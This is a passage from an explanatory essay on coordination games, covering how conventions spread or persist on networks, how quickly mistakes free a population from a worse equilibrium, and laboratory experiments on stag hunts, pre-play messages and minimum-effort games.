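
Only cohesive groups can stop the better option from spreading by best replies. When it stops spreading, each person who has not adopted it must have less than a third of their links to adopters, or they would have switched. More than two thirds of their links are therefore to other non-adopters, which makes the non-adopters a cohesive group. A group can be cohesive without being a clique. On a square grid, everyone on one side of a long straight border forms a cohesive group, since even the people at the border have three of their four neighbours on their own side.

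By the same reasoning, two conventions can coexist, but each needs a group cohesive enough to keep it. In a population of 25 families, any arrangement in which each family uses a single service is an equilibrium, so there are more than 33 million equilibria. On an infinite square grid, both actions can coexist whenever the critical share is between 1/4 and 3/4. On a line, they can coexist only when it is exactly 1/2, because a person at a border always has one neighbour using each action.

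Ye, Zino and Cao (2026), in *Awareness in collective decision-making*, give an even smaller example with two groups of three people. Everyone interacts with everyone else in their own group, and a single link joins the groups. One group can keep using the worse option while the other uses the better one, as long as the better option's payoff is at most twice the worse option's. If it is higher, the person in the first group who is linked to the second switches, and the other two follow.

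Cohesion can protect a good convention too. Suppose five stag hunters all hunt with one another, and each also hunts with one hare hunter. Each stag hunter gets 16 from hunting stag and would get 15 from hunting hare. The five can therefore keep hunting stag indefinitely even if everyone else hunts hare, but the hare hunters will never switch to stag.

### How quickly mistakes can free a population

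Best replies alone can keep a family on the worse option forever, but a mistake by one member may lead the family to leave it. How long a population takes to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium then depends on how many people must switch by mistake before best replies lead the rest to follow. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, worked this out for a model in which people are less likely to make a mistake the more it lowers their payoff.

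Their answer can be illustrated with a population that switches from a worse messaging service to a better one, one person at a time. Compared with everyone using the worse service, each link between users of different services counts as a loss of 1, and each link between two users of the better service counts as a gain of 1. The barrier is the largest net loss along the way when people switch in the order that keeps this loss smallest. The typical wait for the whole population to switch grows exponentially with the barrier's height.

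On a ring of any size, the net loss is 2 after the first person switches and 1 after their neighbour does, then it disappears and becomes a gain as more people switch. If 100 people all deal with one another, the net loss grows until a third of them have switched, when it reaches 1,683. Part of the difference arises because everyone has more contacts. But even divided by the number of contacts each person has, the peak loss is 17, compared with 1 on the ring, and it rises to 167 if 1,000 people all deal with one another.

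The number of contacts each person has matters less than whether the change can spread through the network without creating too many mismatched links at once. In random networks where everyone has the same small number of links, the barrier to change grows in proportion to the population unless the better option has a large enough advantage, and the wait can be exponential in the number of people. In networks that can be laid out on a line or a map with only short links, the barrier stays bounded and the change is fast. In networks that combine local links with a few long ones, the change can be fast or slow. If long links become rare quickly enough with distance, only small, tightly connected pockets delay the last stages of the change.

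On a square grid, mistakes can make the better option spread much further. A person switches to the better option when two of their four neighbours use it, so a block of adopters fills out to a rectangle and then stops. If one person beside the rectangle switches by mistake, the people next to them along the edge each have two neighbours using the better option, so they switch too, and soon the whole row has switched. Mistakes can also shrink the rectangle, but Montanari and Saberi explain that a large enough rectangle grows faster than it shrinks, and that the size it needs doesn't depend on the size of the population.

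The families that stop contagion can therefore help a population reach the risk-dominant equilibrium when its members make mistakes. A family of four that switches without outside help faces a barrier of 5, however many other families there are. If its outside contacts have already switched, the barrier is 1. Morris notes that Young found a general version of this in 1998. If everyone belongs to a small close-knit group, the population moves to the risk-dominant equilibrium quickly, even if the groups have no links to each other, because each group can switch without waiting for a majority of the population.

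### Time limits that hold for any network

Researchers rarely know exactly who deals with whom. Kreindler and Young (2014), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, found limits on the wait that hold whatever the network looks like. In their main model, a new option pays 1 + α when two people match on it, the old one pays 1, and a mismatch pays nothing. If a share x of a person's contacts use the new option, the chance that the person chooses it when revising is

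1 / (1 + exp(β[1 − (2 + α)x])).

A larger β means fewer mistakes. The error rate that Kreindler and Young quote is the chance that someone chooses the new option when none of their contacts use it. A period is long enough for each person to revise once on average.

In Kreindler and Young's model, a new option reaches half the population in fewer than 80 periods on average if the error rate is at least 5 percent and the new option's payoff is at least 150 percent higher than the old one's. If the network is irregular, people with more contacts get more weight in calculating that half. Kreindler and Young give the example of a new communication technology that is twice as good as the old one. If people reconsider their choice once a week and the error rate is 10 percent, the new technology becomes widespread in less than seven months.

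Their proof uses the arrangement of adopters that is worst for further adoption, a segregated population in which some people see only adopters and others see hardly any. If the share of people choosing the new option is expected to rise even there, it is expected to rise in any other arrangement. When the new option is twice as good, the error rate is 5 percent and half the population already uses the new option, about 50.6 percent of people revising their choice in the worst arrangement would choose it. This small margin gives a limit of about 180 periods. With a 1 percent error rate, adoption is no longer expected to rise in the worst arrangement, so the method gives no limit.

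These results concern the risk-dominant option, which is sometimes the worse one. When stag hunters consider switching to hare, the payoff differences are the same as for a new option with α = 2. Kreindler and Young's limit for that case is 55 periods at a 5 percent error rate. So if one stag hunter in 20 would hunt hare even when surrounded only by stag hunters, most of the population won't keep hunting stag for long on any network.

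*The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2019) extends the approach to networks that change over time, one-way influence, several competing innovations and many other patterns of error. It also counts people equally, however many contacts they have. In a star network, where everyone else deals only with one central person, Kreindler and Young's weighting counts that person as half the population. The more general limit is looser, at about 320 periods instead of 55 in the example of hare replacing stag.

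None of this contradicts Morris's result that a family can keep the worse option forever, because the people in his model never make mistakes. In Kreindler and Young's model, the mistakes that start a switch to the better option are common. With a 5 percent error rate and an option that is twice as good, a family member whose outside contact has switched will switch too in 32 percent of revisions, although staying has the higher payoff. Once one has switched, each of the other three will do so 81 percent of the time. If every mistake instead had a one-in-a-million chance, the family would wait about 250,000 periods for the first one.

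The limits also hold only if the gain or the error rate is large enough. If both are small, adoption can stall at a low level. Arieli and colleagues prove that in large networks where everyone has the same number of contacts, the wait can then grow exponentially with that number. The length of a period also matters. Eighty periods last about a year and a half if people reconsider weekly, but 80 years if they reconsider yearly.

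### When wider connections help the better option

The results so far mostly concern how a population leaves an existing convention, but *The Network Dynamics of Social and Technological Conventions* (Becker 2020) simulates how it first reaches one. Each of 1,000 people starts with a different option, and the options differ in their payoffs when people match. People usually switch to their best reply but sometimes copy a random neighbour. Nobody can return to an option that has died out, so the first convention is permanent.

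On regular lattices, the best option won more than 99 percent of the time. In random networks with about 20 contacts per person, it won about 70 percent of the time if everyone had the same number of contacts, but only about 15 percent if a few central people had most of the links. Central people can give their own option an early lead even if it is mediocre. Centralised networks settled on a convention faster, but faster networks did not always choose worse. Networks with more links per person and no central figures were both faster and more likely to choose the best option.

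In Becker's model, the best option is also risk-dominant. In a stag hunt where hare is risk-dominant, wide connections can help for a different reason, which is that small clusters of hare hunters have less influence on people who meet many others. Suppose that 80 of 100 people hunt stag, and that people choose stag only if at least 75 percent of those they meet do. If everyone meets everyone, about 80 percent of the people each person meets hunt stag, so the other 20 switch to stag. If the same people stand at random around a ring and meet only their two neighbours, there is a more than 99 percent chance that at least two hare hunters are next to each other, and hare then spreads to everyone.

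Dall'Asta (2021), in *Coordination problems on networks revisited*, reviews earlier findings that denser and more clustered networks favour the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while local interaction favours the risk-dominant one. His own simulations, with 10,000 people and a critical share of 55 percent for the better action, support only part of this. If few people started with the better action, it died out quickly on every network. If at least half did, rewiring some local links into random ones helped it spread. Increasing the average number of links hardly changed which starting points led to the better equilibrium, though it made populations less likely to get stuck between the two. Rewiring also breaks up clusters, so these runs don't support the claim about clustering. Cohesive groups can protect stag hunters, as in the group of five, but only if the group is already hunting stag.

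Random long links can also speed up adoption, although Montanari and Saberi found random networks to be slow. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) studies a ring in which each person has two neighbours on either side and adopts once two of the four have adopted. The better option in the pure coordination game has the same threshold. Starting from two adjacent adopters, adoption spreads by two people per round and reaches everyone in about n/2 rounds, where n is the population size.

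If each person's links to the neighbours two places away are replaced with random links to anyone in the ring, the person next to a group of adopters has only one adopting neighbour, so without mistakes the spread normally stops. If people with one adopting neighbour sometimes adopt anyway, the group slowly grows. When it reaches a length of roughly √n, somebody far away is likely to have random links to two of its members and to adopt, which starts a new group there.

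Apart from a slowly growing factor, this takes time proportional to √n/q, where q is the chance of adopting with only one adopting neighbour. In a large population, long links speed up the spread if q is well above 1/√n, which is one in a thousand for a million people. If q is much smaller, rewiring slows the spread. Eckles and colleagues also found that adopters must not give up the new option too readily, or early adopters switch back before others join them. These conditions help explain why their result differs from that of Montanari and Saberi, in whose model people can always switch back and mistakes become extremely rare. The assumptions of Eckles and colleagues seem more realistic for a costly purchase that people keep for years, but they may not be for a habit that people can drop the next day.

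### Choosing partners and getting noticed

People who can choose their partners may be able to escape an inferior convention without converting their neighbours. Two stag hunters surrounded by hare hunters, for example, can stop dealing with them and hunt together. But Goyal and Vega-Redondo (2005), in *Network Formation and Social Coordination*, found that this freedom leads to the efficient equilibrium only if links cost enough. If each link costs 3.5, a link is worthwhile between two stag hunters, who get 4 from it, but not between two hare hunters, who get 3. If links are nearly free, everyone links to everyone, and the population ends up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. Jackson and Watts (2002), in *On the Formation of Interaction Networks in Social Coordination Games*, let players add and drop links over time and found that several outcomes can survive in the long run, including some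 that are neither efficient nor risk-dominant.

Another way is to start with a group of people who use the new option whatever others do. Ye and colleagues simulated this on a network of 84 people, reconstructed from real interactions, with 16 committed users. Everyone eventually switched when the committed users were the most central people in the network, but only a few others did when they were the least central. Central people can therefore help replace an inferior convention, even though they make a population more likely to settle on one to begin with.

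Ye and colleagues also review models in which people respond to trends. Each person usually makes a best reply to three randomly chosen contacts, but with some probability picks whichever option has just become more popular. If two options are equally good and nobody follows trends, a new one needs more than half the population to start with. If one decision in ten follows the trend, it needs a third of the population. If more than one in nine does, even a very small group of initial users can be enough.

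Making users of the new option more visible has a similar effect. If people are twice as likely to notice them as to notice anyone else, and nobody follows trends, the starting share the new option needs falls from 50 to about 12 percent. For example, households can display stickers showing that they have adopted an environmentally friendly practice.

Ye and colleagues assume that the change is desirable, but trend-following doesn't depend on that. If someone has three contacts and two of them use the new option, it is the best reply even if its payoff is a third lower than the old one's, just as it is when the options are equally good. The one-in-nine threshold is therefore the same, and a population that follows trends this often could abandon a good convention for a worse one.

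## Laboratory experiments with pairs of players

Models predict different equilibria partly because they rest on different assumptions about how people choose. Experimenters can observe these choices directly by paying people to play. In the first experiment on the stag hunt, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, used a version in which hare paid 800 points whatever the other player did, joint stag paid each player 1,000 and stag alone paid nothing. A player should therefore choose stag only if at least 80 percent sure that the other will too. Subjects played 22 rounds with changing partners. Among those who could not communicate, 0 percent of pairs both chose stag in the last 11 rounds. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, reports that these subjects had chosen stag 28 percent of the time in the first 11 rounds, so some of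 them evidently tried stag and gave up.

Early experiments with larger groups also tended to end at the safest outcome. According to Dal Bó and colleagues, these results created a strong belief that risk dominance was the key to behaviour in such games. Devetag and Ortmann (2006) reviewed the evidence in *When and Why?* and concluded instead that failure to reach the better equilibrium is probably the exception.

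### Eight experiments pooled

Dal Bó and colleagues pooled data from eight stag hunt experiments, including the one from 1992. Together these covered 18 versions of the game, 90 sessions and 970 subjects. The subjects could not send messages and changed partners between rounds. Hare was risk-dominant in 14 versions and stag in two.

Round 8 is the natural point of comparison because it is the last round that every experiment reached. By then, nobody was choosing stag in two of the versions. But where hare was risk-dominant, the share of stag choices varied by session from 0 to 100 percent, and in several sessions everyone chose stag. A group can settle on stag even when hare is the safer choice.

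Players chose stag more often in versions where its critical share was lower. Stag is risk-dominant when that share is below one half, but once Dal Bó and colleagues controlled for the share itself, risk dominance made no further difference in round 8. The pooled data are a weak test of the one-half threshold, however, because nearly three quarters of the versions had critical shares between 67 and 80 percent.

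The critical share also left much of the variation in stag rates unexplained. Among versions where it was between 50 and 90 percent, the average rate of stag in round 8 ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Some of this variation may come from how experimenters paired people. Among versions with a critical share of 80 percent, stag was more common where the same two people could expect to meet more often.

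### Sixteen games on one screen

To vary the payoffs more systematically, Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment in which subjects played 16 stag hunts at once. Joint stag always paid 90 points and joint hare 60. Stag alone paid between 10 and 40, and hare against stag paid between 25 and 85. Seventy students at Brown University played all 16 games in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. These are nine of the games:

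| Stag alone pays | Hare against stag pays | Critical share of stag | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85 | 91% | 40% | 9% |
| 40 | 85 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 20 | 65 | 62% | 47% | 20% |
| 10 | 45 | 53% | 43% | 19% |
| 20 | 45 | 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 40 | 65 | 44% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | 25 | 43% | 63% | 57% |
| 30 | 45 | 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 40 | 25 | 24% | 84% | 97% |

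If payoff dominance determined what subjects chose, most would have chosen stag in all 16 games. By round 15, most did so in only seven. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that risk dominance is not a reliable rule either, because stag was risk-dominant in eight games and its share was far below 100 percent in several of them. That is fair if a rule has to predict what a whole group will do, but risk dominance predicted the majority's choice well. It was right in 14 of the 16 games, with one exact tie and one clear miss. In the game it missed, stag was risk-dominant, with a critical share of 47 percent, but only 40 percent of subjects chose it.

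The size of stag's basin of attraction also affected how many subjects chose stag, but a larger basin made a big difference only when stag was risk-dominant, and little difference when hare was. So a basin size of one half, where risk dominance switches from hare to stag, looks like a special point in this experiment, though it did not in the pooled data.

Different sessions of the same game could end very differently. In the game where stag alone paid 10 and hare against stag paid 25, the share choosing stag rose above 90 percent in one session and fell below 20 percent in another, though the subjects came from the same university. The most likely explanation is that the two groups' early choices differed by chance and each group then learned from its own history, as in the models where a population's starting point determines which equilibrium it reaches.

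### Attitudes to risk, and games played alone

Risk aversion could have explained the one game where the prediction from risk dominance was wrong. For example, if players value money by its square root, the critical share in that game rises from 47 to 54 percent, which makes hare the risk-dominant choice.

Dal Bó and colleagues tested whether risk aversion explains why people choose hare. Instead of dollars, another 70 students earned chances of winning a $35 prize, so a subject with 60 points had a 60 percent chance of winning. With only one prize, cautious and bold players should both want as many points as possible. The results were almost the same as before. The two groups differed significantly in three of the 16 games in the first round and in none by the last. Each group consisted of only four sessions, and sessions varied a lot, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. But risk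 aversion doesn't seem to be the main reason people choose hare.

Giving subjects only one game made a much larger difference. A further 134 students played a single game each, with a critical share for stag of either 40 or 62 percent. In both games, stag was more common than when the same game appeared among 16, and the gap widened after the first rounds. Hare is risk-dominant in the 62 percent game, and when that game was one of 16, only 20 percent of subjects were choosing stag at the end. When it was the only game, the share choosing stag rose with experience to a high level.

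Dal Bó and colleagues suspected that 16 games were harder to think about than one. To test this, they made the single games more complicated by adding three actions, but behaviour hardly changed. They found better support for the idea that subjects carry over their choices from one game to another. In the first round, subjects were more likely to choose stag in a game if the games next to it on the screen had lower critical shares for stag.

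The stakes may also have contributed. Each subject was paid for one randomly chosen decision, at $35 per 100 points, so the 30-point difference between joint stag and joint hare was worth $10.50 in that decision. Averaged over the 240 decisions in 16 games, the difference was worth about 4 cents per decision. Subjects who played a single game had more reason to pay attention, because the difference was worth 70 cents per decision.

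### Does it matter how much better joint stag is?

Risk dominance does not depend on how much more joint stag pays than joint hare. In the table, however, half of the subjects ended up choosing stag in a game with a critical share of 80 percent, against 19 percent in a game with a critical share of 53 percent. Joint stag paid 30 points more than joint hare in both games, but the deviation losses were only 5 and 20 points in the first and 45 and 50 in the second. Perhaps people are more willing to try for the extra 30 points when they lose less by choosing the wrong action.

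Ryan Kendall tested the effect of the payoffs more directly in 2022. *Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024) describes two of Kendall's games. In both, the critical share of stag was 54 percent and the deviation losses added up to 24 points. Silva's figures imply that joint stag yielded 1 point more than joint hare in one game and 71 points more in the other. In the game with the 1-point difference, the share of subjects choosing stag fell from 64 percent in the first round to 50 percent by round 75. In the game with the 71-point difference, it rose from 81 to 88 percent.

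Kendall explains such differences by splitting the payoffs into three parts. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 3, they are as follows:

- The "kernel" is the average of the four payoffs, 2.5.
- The "strategic" part is half of each deviation loss, 0.5 for stag and 1.5 for hare.
- The "behavioral" part measures how much a player benefits when the *other* player hunts stag. A player's two payoffs against stag average 3.5 and those against hare average 1.5. Half the difference is 1.

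The fine of 3 for meeting a stag hunter, discussed earlier as an objection to payoff dominance, lowers the behavioral part from 1 to −0.5 but doesn't change the strategic part, which alone determines best replies. Kendall argues that the usual measures predict behavior poorly because they leave out the behavioral part.

Silva agrees that something is missing but thinks it is the difference between the payoffs from joint stag and joint hare. In data from ten experiments, with 33 games and 2,528 choices, this difference helped predict subjects' choices, but the behavioral part did not. Kendall's pair of games doesn't separate the two explanations, because raising the behavioral part by 1 while the deviation losses stay fixed always raises the payoff difference by 2.

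Silva's own measure, "relative salience", compares how attractive stag is for its payoff with how attractive hare is for its safety. In the notation used earlier, the formula favours stag when

a − d > (d − b) − (a − c).

The left side is the advantage of joint stag over joint hare, and the right side is how much more a player loses by leaving joint hare than by leaving joint stag. In the usual stag hunt these are 1 and 2, so hare is favoured. Stag would be favoured if the payoff to hare were below about 2.67, whereas it becomes risk-dominant only when that payoff is below 2.

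Silva reports that relative salience predicts choices better than risk dominance and other existing measures. However, relative salience is better at ranking games than at predicting which action most subjects will settle on. The formula favours stag in 14 of the 16 games in the Brown experiment, but most subjects ended up choosing stag in only seven. Silva also notes that groups seem to need a larger advantage in salience to converge on stag than on hare.

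Repeated play makes it hard to separate subjects' responses to the payoffs from their responses to what happened in earlier rounds. Jagau (2024), in *To Catch a Stag*, avoided this by giving subjects no feedback between choices and varying payoff dominance and risk dominance independently. Each had its own significant effect. Jagau also asked subjects what they expected others to do. Differences in these expectations could account for the responses to risk dominance and most of the responses to payoff dominance.

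That last result bears on the objection that payoff dominance relies on more than a player's own incentives. Jagau's subjects seem to have responded to the advantage of both choosing stag mainly because they expected others to respond to it, which is a good reason.

Other experimenters came to different conclusions. McDaniel's review of this work in *Coordination in games with incomplete information* (2011) reports that Schmidt and colleagues found that behaviour changed with the riskiness of the payoffs but not with the advantage of joint stag. Battalio and colleagues compared three games with the same critical share, in which the deviation losses added up to 15, 25 and 50 points, and found that larger losses led to more hare. But their payoffs imply that joint stag's advantage fell from 33 to 25 to 5 points as the losses grew. Their result therefore fits Silva's and Jagau's view about as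 well as their own.

Changes that should not matter under any of these theories can still affect what players choose. In *Loss Avoidance as Selection Principle*, Rydval and Ortmann had students in Prague play several stag hunts once each without feedback. In one, joint stag paid 80 Czech koruna, stag alone 10 and hare 50, and 48 percent chose stag. When they subtracted 60 from every payoff, hare became a certain loss of 10, and 58 percent chose stag. They suggest that people avoid an option that is sure to lose money and expect others to avoid it too. The effect disappeared when all the payoffs were tripled. About 47 percent then chose stag whether or not hare meant a loss, perhaps because a player who chose stag alone in the version with losses would now lose 150.

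### Are promises to hunt stag empty?

Aumann argued that a promise to hunt stag gives the listener no information if the speaker would want the other player to hunt stag whatever the speaker planned to do. Experimenters have tested this by letting one player (one-way communication) or both players (two-way communication) make a non-binding announcement of what they intend to do before choosing. *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, by Ellingsen and Östling, compares the percentage of pairs that reached joint stag in such experiments, including those by Clark, Kay and Sefton and by Duffy and Feltovich. The pooled data also include results from both of these studies.

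| Experiment | Does a hare hunter gain if the other hunts stag? | No messages | One-way | Two-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | No | 0% | 53% | 91% |
| Clark, Kay and Sefton, same payoffs | No | 2% | not tested | 70% |
| Duffy and Feltovich | No | 61% | 84% | not tested |
| Charness | Yes | 16% | 86% | not tested |
| Clark, Kay and Sefton, second game | Yes | not listed | not tested | 19% |

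Aumann's argument applies only to the last two rows of the table, where the results differ widely. Charness ran his experiment in Barcelona with three sets of payoffs, for which the critical share of stag was 67, 83 and 87.5 percent. One player in each pair ticked a box on a slip of paper to indicate an intended choice, and then both players chose. Senders announced stag 95 percent of the time. When they did, senders and receivers each chose it 94 percent of the time. Without messages, subjects chose stag only 35 percent of the time.

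To test whether people simply felt bound by a written promise, Charness had other subjects send the same kind of message before a prisoner's dilemma. Senders announced cooperation 79 percent of the time, but only 10 percent of all choices were cooperative. People were willing to break their word when they could earn more by doing so. In the stag hunt, by contrast, a player earns more by keeping a promise that the other player believes.

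Receivers had less to gain from trusting the message than one would expect from the overall figures. In the version with the highest critical share, 87.5 percent, senders kept their promise in 79 of 89 cases, or about 89 percent. A receiver who believed them earned about 80 pesetas on average from stag and would have earned about 79 from hare. If two more senders had broken their promises, hare would have been the better reply.

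Clark, Kay and Sefton used the same critical share of 87.5 percent in their second game but let both players send messages by computer. According to Charness, their subjects announced stag 81 percent of the time and chose it 42 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent without messages. Even after both players had announced stag, only half of the choices were stag, compared with 96 percent in the game with the payoffs from 1992. The messages in the second game therefore carried some information, but too little to make stag worth choosing.

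Charness offers several possible reasons for the gap between his results and theirs. Two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, a message on paper may be more believable than one on a screen, and the students in Barcelona may already have trusted one another more. An experiment by Burton, Loomes and Sefton gives some support to the first reason. In their stag hunt, both players chose stag 52 percent of the time with one-way messages and 34 percent with two-way messages. Cooper and colleagues, however, had found that pairs chose stag together more often with two-way messages.

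Clark, Kay and Sefton also tested a third game, which removed hare hunters' reason to lie: players who intended to hunt hare did better if the other player hunted hare too. Subjects announced stag only about half the time and chose it about 30 percent of the time. McDaniel quotes their observation that many subjects seemed to use the messages to secure the worse equilibrium, in which both players hunt hare.

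Charness also tested Farrell's suggestion that the order of choice and message matters. In these sessions, senders wrote down their choice before filling in the message, and everyone knew this. Senders still announced stag 82 percent of the time, but they had chosen it in only about half of those cases. Subjects changed partners within groups of six, and results differed widely between groups. In one group, all 60 choices by senders and receivers after a stag message were stag, while in another only 3 of 46 were. Overall, Charness could not distinguish the rate of stag from the rate without messages.

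Aumann's logic holds whether the sender chooses before or after sending the message, since the sender has the same reason to announce stag either way. But the problem seems easier to see when the choice comes first. A receiver who knows that the choice is already on paper may wonder why the sender would bother to say "stag", whereas a message sent before the choice looks more like a plan.

Ellingsen and Östling explain the success of messages by assuming that people reason only a few steps ahead and tell the truth when they have nothing to gain from lying. The simplest reasoners in their model expect the other player to choose at random but announce that choice honestly, so they believe the messages they receive. A sender who thinks one step further expects to be believed, so she announces that she will hunt stag and does so. In this model, messages work because some receivers are credulous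 or because senders think they are. Aumann's players know that everyone is rational, so they cannot count on a receiver being credulous.

Messages may be less useful when one player doesn't know which game they are playing. In McDaniel's experiment, one player knew whether the payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, while the other knew only the probability of each. In some sessions the informed player could send a message, but benefited from it only when the stag hunt's better equilibrium was also risk-dominant.

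### Global games in the laboratory

According to the theory of global games, slight private uncertainty about the payoffs should lead rational players to the risk-dominant equilibrium. Experimenters have tested this with a stag hunt in which the payoff from the safe action changed every round. The risky action paid 500 if the other player also chose it and 100 otherwise. Some groups saw the exact payoff of the safe action, while others saw only private estimates. In theory, players with private estimates should choose the risky action only when the safe action pays less than 300.

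Over 100 rounds, the two kinds of group behaved similarly, and both came closer to the payoff-dominant rule, which is to take the risk whenever the safe action pays less than 500. This was also the most common rule among subjects who described following an exact one. Private doubts therefore did not have the effect the theory predicts. The changing payoffs may have helped people coordinate, because the risky action was an easy choice in some rounds, which gave the group practice at choosing it together. McDaniel reports that Rankin and colleagues also found play moving towards the payoff-dominant equilibrium when subjects played 75 stag hunts with varying payoffs.

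Goryunov and Rigos (2020), in *Discontinuous and Continuous Stochastic Choice and Coordination in the Lab*, found behaviour closer to the theory under one condition. Their subjects played a two-person game in which investing paid off only if circumstances were good enough and the partner invested too. The chance that a subject invested changed gradually as circumstances improved when the screen displayed them one way, but jumped at a cutoff when the display was slightly different.

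In theory, if both players can switch sharply at the same point, each can be nearly certain what the other will do on either side of it, so many different cutoffs are equilibria. If their choices change only gradually, a player near the cutoff can't be sure what the other will do, and only the risk-dominant equilibrium remains. Goryunov and Rigos found that average behaviour matched the risk-dominant equilibrium when responses were gradual and was closer to the payoff-dominant one when they were sharp. They did not find the variety of equilibria that the theory allows when responses are sharp.

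The two experiments are compatible if behavior depends on how precisely people can condition their choices, not just on whether their information is private. A subject with a slightly wrong estimate can still follow a sharp rule such as "invest below 500". This interpretation is tentative because the experiments differ in many other ways.

### Students, short sessions and small stakes

In the laboratory, an experimenter can change one payoff or add a message and keep everything else the same. If behaviour then differs, that is good evidence that the change caused it. Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know people's payoffs well enough to calculate a critical share.

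The number of choices can make the results look more precise than they are. The first 70 subjects in the Brown experiment made 16,800 choices, but in only four sessions, and the people in a session learn from one another. If one of four sessions can end above 90 percent stag and another below 20 percent, the average for that game might well differ in another four sessions. Charness dealt with this by treating each group of six as a single observation, which left him with only six observations for the test of message order.

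Sessions are also far too short to test the long-run models, in which even ten people may take millions of periods to leave an equilibrium. A session of 15 or even 100 rounds can show which equilibrium a group of strangers reaches, but not whether they would still be there after years of occasional mistakes.

Most of the subjects were university students who did not know whom they were playing. At Brown, the actions were called "1" and "2". These conditions keep friendship, reputation and familiar labels from influencing the results, but people outside the laboratory use all three to coordinate. Groups of students may also differ. Charness suspected that his students trusted one another more than those in Manchester did.

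These experiments involved small sums of money. Charness's subjects earned about $10 each, and Rydval and Ortmann paid only about 15 percent of their pairs. Tripling the payoffs in Prague made no difference as long as nobody could lose money, but the original payoffs were small, so the increase was too. In the first part of the Brown experiment, the worst-paid student still left with $17. No laboratory can afford to test whether people would hunt stag in Carlsson and van Damme's bet, where misplaced trust costs $90,000.

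## Laboratory experiments on groups, precedent and escape from a bad equilibrium

Pairs of strangers sometimes reach the better equilibrium even when hare is the safer choice, but larger groups rarely do if success depends on every member. The classic evidence comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), which used the minimum-effort game, a stag hunt with several players and seven levels of effort. Economists also call it the weak-link game because the lowest effort in the group limits everyone's payoff.

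### The minimum-effort game

Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, describes the design. Groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking. In each round, a student earned, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each student got $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 got only $0.10. Any effort level is an equilibrium if the whole group chooses it, because a student who alone goes one level higher pays 10 cents and gains nothing, while one who alone goes one level lower saves 10 cents but loses 20.

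The students' first choices varied widely, but after the third round the lowest effort was 1 in all seven groups. By the tenth round, 72 percent of students were choosing 1. Some groups then played a version in which effort cost nothing, so 7 was at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other players did. In that version, 84 percent chose 7 in the first round and 96 percent did by the fifth. When the cost returned, effort fell again, and within five rounds 84 percent were choosing 1.

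Crawford concludes that the students understood their incentives and that strategic uncertainty caused the collapse. Their recent success did little to prevent it. If each of 14 other people has a 96 percent chance of choosing 7, the chance that all 14 choose it is only about 56 percent.

### Why group size matters

High effort pays only if everyone else joins in, as in a stag hunt that needs every hunter. In this game, a player choosing between a higher and a lower effort gains as much from the higher one if everyone else also chooses it as she loses if someone chooses the lower one. The higher effort is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that everyone else will choose it is at least one half. If each of the n − 1 others chooses it independently with probability p, that chance is p to the power n − 1. A player in a pair needs to be 50 percent sure of the other person, but a player in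 a group of 15 needs to be about 95 percent sure of each of the others.

*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collects results from several experiments with variants of the game. The table combines them with the confidence needed under the payoffs above.

| Group size | Groups | Confidence needed in each other player | Lowest effort was 7 in round 5 | Lowest effort was 1 in round 5 |
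|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 50% | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 71% | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 87% | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 91% | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 92% | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | about 95% | 0% | 100% |

Adding a third player makes a large difference. With two players, high and low effort are equally risky, so a player who is slightly optimistic about the other will choose high effort. With three, a player needs to be optimistic about both of the others to choose it.

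The students in the 1990 experiment were paired just after their large groups had collapsed twice, yet 12 of the 14 pairs that stayed together reached joint effort of 7. When students changed partners every round, their efforts showed no clear trend. A student with a permanent partner can choose 7 at a loss for a few rounds in the hope that the partner will follow. Crawford thinks the students tried to influence one another's later choices only in the permanent pairs, so pairs seem to succeed because of lasting contact as well as small size.

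Learning by imitation pushes effort down further in large groups. Whoever chooses the lowest effort in a group always earns the most that round, so people who copy the highest earner choose that effort too.

### When the median counts instead of the minimum

A small change in the rules makes groups much more stable. In *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1991), groups of nine again chose efforts from 1 to 7, but payoffs depended on the group's median effort. In the main version, matching everyone else at 7 still paid $1.30 and matching at 1 still paid $0.70. A player lost 5 cents for being one level from the median, 20 cents for two levels and 45 cents for three.

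With a few minor exceptions, every group converged within ten rounds on the median of its first round. A group that started with a median of 5 stayed at 5, although all nine players would have earned 20 cents more per round at 7. But in the large minimum-effort groups, the starting point did not affect the outcome.

The games differ in how much damage one person can do. In the median game, if eight people choose 5 and one chooses 1, the median is still 5, and only the person who chose 1 loses money. In the minimum-effort game, the same choice makes 1 the best reply for everybody. A precedent can therefore last when a few deviations don't change the best reply, but a good precedent is very fragile when a single deviation does.

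### Is the precedent really the cause?

Van Huyck and his colleagues wrote that "the historical accident of the initial median" determined the outcome of the median game. But the initial median may not have been an accident. Some groups may have contained more cautious people, who chose low effort at the start and would have kept choosing it whatever happened in the first round.

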